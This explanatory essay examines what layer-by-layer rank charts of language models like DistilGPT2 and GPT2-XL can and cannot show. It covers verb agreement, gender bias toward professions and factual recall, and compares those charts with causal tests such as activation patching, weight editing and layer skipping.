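An orderly pattern can appear even in a model that has learned nothing about language. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a model's top-ranked token stops changing. In GPT2-XL, the token in first place tended to become fixed first, then the one in second place, then the third, and so on. A GPT2-XL with random weights showed the same tendency up to fourth place.

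The tendency is modest. In their 2024 preprint, Lioubashevski and colleagues scored the order from −1 to 1, counting ties as disagreement. The trained model averaged 0.19 and the untrained one 0.08, both higher than shuffled orders would produce.

The researchers propose that the model works through a series of tasks, finding the best token, then the second best, and so on. They support this by showing that a simple classifier could tell from a hidden state which of these tasks the model was supposedly working on. The classifier was right 91% of the time in the trained GPT2-XL, where chance was 20%, and 86% of the time in the untrained one, where chance was 33%.

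But part of the order follows from how rankings change. Suppose the top three tokens are "red", "blue" and "the". If "blue" and "the" swap, second place changes but first place doesn't. For first place to change while "blue" stays second, "the" or a lower token has to jump over "blue" into first place within a single layer. Such jumps are rare when scores change in small steps, so first place will usually be fixed no later than second, even without a series of tasks or any training.

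The researchers also copied hidden states between pairs of positions where GPT2-XL eventually predicted the same word but fixed it at very different layers. They took the state from the position where the word was fixed earlier and inserted it into the other. If the copied state came from a layer before the word was fixed, the word almost never became fixed at the layer where they inserted the state. If it came from that point or later, the word often did. They interpret this as a switch that moves the model on to its next task. We would also expect this result if the copied state simply contained a strong lead for the word, which later layers left in place.

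They also found that when the trained model's top token was wrong, its second-ranked token was correct 32% of the time if that token had become fixed at least seven layers before the end, but only 17% of the time if it became fixed in the last layer. Sampling can pick either kind of token, and it uses only the final scores, not the layer at which a token became fixed.

*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that untrained, randomly initialized transformers also favour some tokens far more than others, even on random input, and that their hidden states for different texts point in similar directions.

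The climb toward rank 1 in the columns of Alammar's country list is weak evidence of learned processing. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so the state a few layers before the end already contains most of the final sum. The token that ranks first at the end therefore tends to rank high shortly before it, even in a model with random weights. The differences between columns are better evidence, since random weights would not be expected to make full stops, list numbers and country names settle in that order. Running the same text through an untrained GPT2-Large, and charting the ranks of the tokens it places first at the final layer, would show how much of the climb comes from the architecture alone.

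## Choosing between two words: can the chart show which layer decides?

In three more of Alammar's examples, DistilGPT2 must pick a singular or plural verb, " man" or " woman" for a profession, and a location for Heathrow Airport. Each time, the decisive change appears in layer 5, the last of the model's six layers. However, a chart of ranks is weak evidence that layer 5 handles grammar, gender and geography.

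### A singular or a plural verb

The verb example comes from Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They gave a neural network the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and had it guess whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is "cabinet". They call "cabinet" an attractor, meaning a noun between subject and verb that differs from the subject in number. A network that makes the verb agree with the latest noun will get such sentences wrong. At the time, a network trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases.

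Alammar gave DistilGPT2 this prompt and its mirror image, and charted the ranks of " is" and " are".

| | "The keys to the cabinet" | "The key to the cabinets" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verb | " are" | " is" |
| Ranked higher after layers 0 to 4 | " is" | " is" |
| Ranked higher after layer 5 | " are" | " is" |

Every layer correctly prefers " is" on the second prompt, but layers 0 to 4 also prefer it on the first, where it is wrong. A fixed preference for " is" would produce the same results, so the early layers' correct answer is not evidence that they track the subject's number. Such a preference is often right by luck because many subjects are singular, including 68% of those in the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues used. The early layers are not following the nearest noun either, since they would then rank " are" above " is" after "cabinets".

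After layer 5, the higher-ranked of the two verbs agrees with the subject in both prompts. It also agrees with the first noun, which is the subject here. The prompt "The toys that the boy" would test which noun the ranking follows, because the next verb has to agree with "boy" and the first noun is "toys".

The early preference may be for a common word rather than for the singular. With ordinary verbs, the plural is the plain form ("approve") and the singular adds an "s" ("approves"). Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) tested such verbs in GPT-2 Medium in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, and found that the model favoured the correct form more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones in every sentence structure. If DistilGPT2's early layers preferred " approve" to " approves" on both of Alammar's prompts, a general preference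 for singular verbs could not explain it.

Ranks can also hide progress. If we define the lead of " are" as its logit minus the logit of " is", Alammar's chart shows only whether this lead is positive or negative. The numbers below are invented, but they would put the two verbs in the same order as in Alammar's charts.

| After layer | Lead of " are", "The keys to the cabinet" | Lead of " are", "The key to the cabinets" | Difference |
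|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | −7 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | −7 | 8 |

In this example, the difference between the two prompts' leads reaches three quarters of its final size by layer 4. Layer 5 adds the rest, which happens to take one lead past zero. Subtracting one prompt's lead from the other's cancels any fixed preference for " is", so the last column is a better measure of whether the model tracks grammatical number. Readers can compute this difference from the hidden states that Ecco stores, ideally applying the final layer normalization at every layer.

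Alammar's two prompts differ in both nouns, so even this measure could not show whether "keys" or "cabinet" made the difference. Separating their effects would take four prompts, one for each combination of "key" or "keys" with "cabinet" or "cabinets".

### A doctor and a nurse

For gender, Alammar compared the rankings of " man" and " woman" after a prompt about a doctor and another about a nurse. Layers 0 to 4 rank " man" higher for both prompts. Layer 5 reverses that order for the nurse but not for the doctor.

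As with the verbs, the early layers rank the same word higher for both prompts, so their ranking of " man" first for the doctor isn't evidence that they link doctors with men. The final ranking does differ between the professions, which is evidence that DistilGPT2 associates them with gender, at least with this wording.

The chart doesn't show that the model associates doctors with men in particular. The model might rank " man" first for almost anyone, with "nurse" as the exception. A neutral prompt about "a person" would help check this.

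We also can't predict how the model treats other professions from how it treats a doctor and a nurse. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. With the template "The X said that", DistilGPT2's probability for "he" ranged from 1.1% to 31.8%, depending on the profession. Across several GPT-2 models, the size of the effect correlated at only 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

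Vig and colleagues measured the effect by replacing each profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. In their example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that". With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 2.4% and 31.5%. The ratio of "he" to "she" therefore rises about 94-fold, from 0.14 to 13.1. Only part of this rise reflects bias. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse" would still show a 13-fold rise, and the rest comes from this model's preference for "she" after "nurse".

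### Heathrow: readable, caused or stored

In the third example, DistilGPT2 correctly places Heathrow in London. " London" ranks 37th after layer 4 and first after layer 5, the last layer. In a thread about the article, Alammar asked which layer stored this knowledge. Ecco's project page has a similar chart for a 12-layer model, along with the question of how much each layer contributed to the word's ranking. In that chart, too, the last layer moves " London" to first place.

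The final rank of 1 doesn't show what the model knows, because greedy decoding always picks the word ranked 1 at the last layer. If DistilGPT2 had wrongly answered " Paris", the chart for " Paris" would also have ended at 1, and only the ranks at earlier layers could have been different.

The jump from rank 37 to rank 1 supports the claim that " London" becomes readable at layer 5, meaning that the output head ranks it first there. A stronger claim, that layer 5's computation caused the rise, is less certain, partly because the last row apparently includes a normalization that the earlier rows lack. The strongest claim, and the one behind Alammar's question, is that layer 5's weights store the fact.

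Ranks are also a poor measure of how much each layer contributed. Suppose each of four layers raises the logit of " London" by 2. Its rank might go from 20,000 to 3,000, then 400, 37 and 1, depending on how many other words it overtakes at each step. The last layer looks decisive because it moves the word into first place, although all four layers raised the logit equally.

Another invented model shows how a layer can make a word rise without storing the fact behind it. Its hidden state has two numbers and starts at (0, 0). The output head reads only the second number, and scores " London" higher when that number is positive and " Paris" higher when it is negative. Layer A adds 1 to the first number when the prompt is about Heathrow and subtracts 1 when it is about the Eiffel Tower. Layer B multiplies the first number by 5 and adds the result to the second.

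| Heathrow prompt | After layer A | After layer B | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | (1, 0) | (1, 5) | " London" |
| Skip layer A | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Tie |
| Skip layer B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Tie |
| Use layer A's contribution from the Eiffel Tower prompt | (−1, 0) | (−1, −5) | " Paris" |

A layer-by-layer chart would show " London" taking the lead at layer B. Skipping either layer removes that lead, so the answer depends on both. But only layer A responds differently to Heathrow and the Eiffel Tower. Layer B applies the same rule to every prompt, and it produces " Paris" when layer A's contribution is replaced with the one from the Eiffel Tower prompt.

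The late rise of "plasma" in nostalgebraist's example suggests that information can be hidden in this way in real models too. A layer-by-layer chart shows the model's computation without changing it, but finding a cause takes an experiment that removes or replaces part of that computation and then measures the output.

### Causal tests of agreement and gender

Researchers have run such experiments on DistilGPT2 for verbs and professions. Finlayson and colleagues used sentences such as "The mother behind the cars", which have the same structure as "The keys to the cabinet". They changed the subject from singular to plural, or the reverse, and recorded the value of each neuron (each number in the hidden states). They then ran the original sentence with one neuron set to its value from the changed sentence, and measured how far the model's preference shifted toward the other verb form.

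The effects of the most influential neurons peaked at the bottom layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. The pattern was similar across GPT-2 sizes. In models with random weights, the effects were tiny at the bottom and near zero above it, so the second peak comes from training.

The last layer may play a part in agreement despite the zero. Finlayson and colleagues followed the method of Vig and colleagues, who replaced neurons at the position of the changed word. If Finlayson and colleagues did the same, they replaced neurons at "mother", while the model predicts the verb from the position of "cars". Information moves between positions only through attention, and no attention step follows the last layer, so changing that layer's output at "mother" cannot affect the verb, whatever the layer does at "cars". When the subject came directly before the verb, the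 two positions were the same, and the effects grew toward the top layers.

The upper-middle peak is more informative because it suggests that the model still uses the subject's number at that depth and that later layers carry it to the position of the prediction. Alammar asks whether agreement is handled by layer 5 or by a circuit, a group of components working together across several layers. These results favour a circuit, although layer 5 could still perform the circuit's last step.

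For professions, Vig and colleagues found the strongest neuron effects in the word vectors that enter the stack and in the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle. Part of this result comes from the method, because replacing every number in the vector for "nurse" with those for "man" would amount to replacing the word. Even so, the model's input already contains information that affects the choice of pronoun. In Alammar's chart, by contrast, " woman" overtakes " man" only in the last layer.

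### Looking for where a fact is stored

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts much like the one about Heathrow. One of their examples is that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran GPT2-XL three times on each of 1,000 factual prompts:

1. They ran the prompt normally and saved all the hidden states.
2. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, here "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
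3. They kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the normal run, and checked how much of the correct answer's probability came back.

The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this effect came through the feed-forward steps. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects. Meng and colleagues considered this unsurprising because the model makes its prediction there.

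If DistilGPT2 works in a similar way, the important step for Heathrow happens in the middle layers, at the last token of the airport's name. Alammar's chart covers only the last token of the prompt, so it would not show this step unless the prompt ended with the name.

A hidden state can contain a fact without showing which weights supplied it. Meng and colleagues therefore also edited the weights of a single middle feed-forward layer to make the model give a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edits worked well, and they took this as evidence that middle feed-forward layers store facts.

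A year later, Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed that this inference was weak in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If edits work because they change the place where a fact is stored, they should work best at the layers where restoring a state has the largest effect. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the restoration results for each fact raised this to only 94.8%.

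The scores varied little, since the edits averaged over 96% of the maximum possible score at every layer tested except the last. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, where the restoration results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Editing a layer can evidently override a fact that the layer did not supply. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to do so. So even a successful edit to layer 5 would not show that DistilGPT2 had stored Heathrow's location there.

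### What late layers contribute

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the contribution of late layers in much larger models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B, by skipping one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the layers after it computed, but it changed the output about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Skipping late layers only at earlier positions in the text barely changed the predictions for later tokens.

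Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the prediction of the next token and doesn't produce results that other layers build on. The logit lens's top five tokens begin to match the model's final ones at about the depth where the effect on later tokens fades, which fits this conclusion. In a question that required two facts, they also replaced the hidden states of individual tokens with an uninformative average. Doing this in the second half had little effect on the answer, which suggests that the necessary information had already been gathered in the first half.

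A refinement can still decide between two words when their scores are close. In the invented verb example, layer 5 reversed the order with a small change, moving the lead of " are" from −1 to 1. The last layer of DistilGPT2 could likewise move " London" into first place by strengthening an answer that earlier layers had prepared.

This is plausible for DistilGPT2, but the evidence is indirect. The main experiments used ten maths problems, and the last few layers of Llama were an exception to some of the patterns. DistilGPT2 has only six layers, so its last layer may also have to do work that a larger model finishes by the middle. Skipping a layer also gives the later layers inputs unlike those in training, so some of the change in output may come from those unfamiliar inputs rather than from losing what the skipped layer computes.

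In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence by training lenses for many components of large models and testing where interventions worked. They found that a behaviour could be easiest to see in one component but easiest to change in another. Layer 5 may therefore not be the best place to start when correcting DistilGPT2's choice of verb.

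### From a chart to a testable hypothesis

Alammar was cautious in interpreting these charts, presenting the role of layer 5 as an open question and advising readers to use visualizations as a starting point for hypotheses. The Ecco paper, however, asks why five layers "fail" to rank " are" above " is". "Fail" is misleading, because training penalises only the model's final output. An early layer can do useful work for later ones even if the output head ranks the wrong verb higher at that layer.

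A researcher can test the question about agreement directly by running DistilGPT2 on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", which differ only in the subject. The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the hidden state after layer 4 at "cabinet" with the one from the second run. Every other position stays unchanged, so layer 5 can still get the plural from "keys".

If layer 5 alone carries information about the subject's number to the end of the prompt, the replacement should make almost no difference, and " are" should still rank above " is". If earlier layers have already done so, the lead of " are" should shrink or disappear, even though " is" ranked higher at all of those layers in Alammar's chart.
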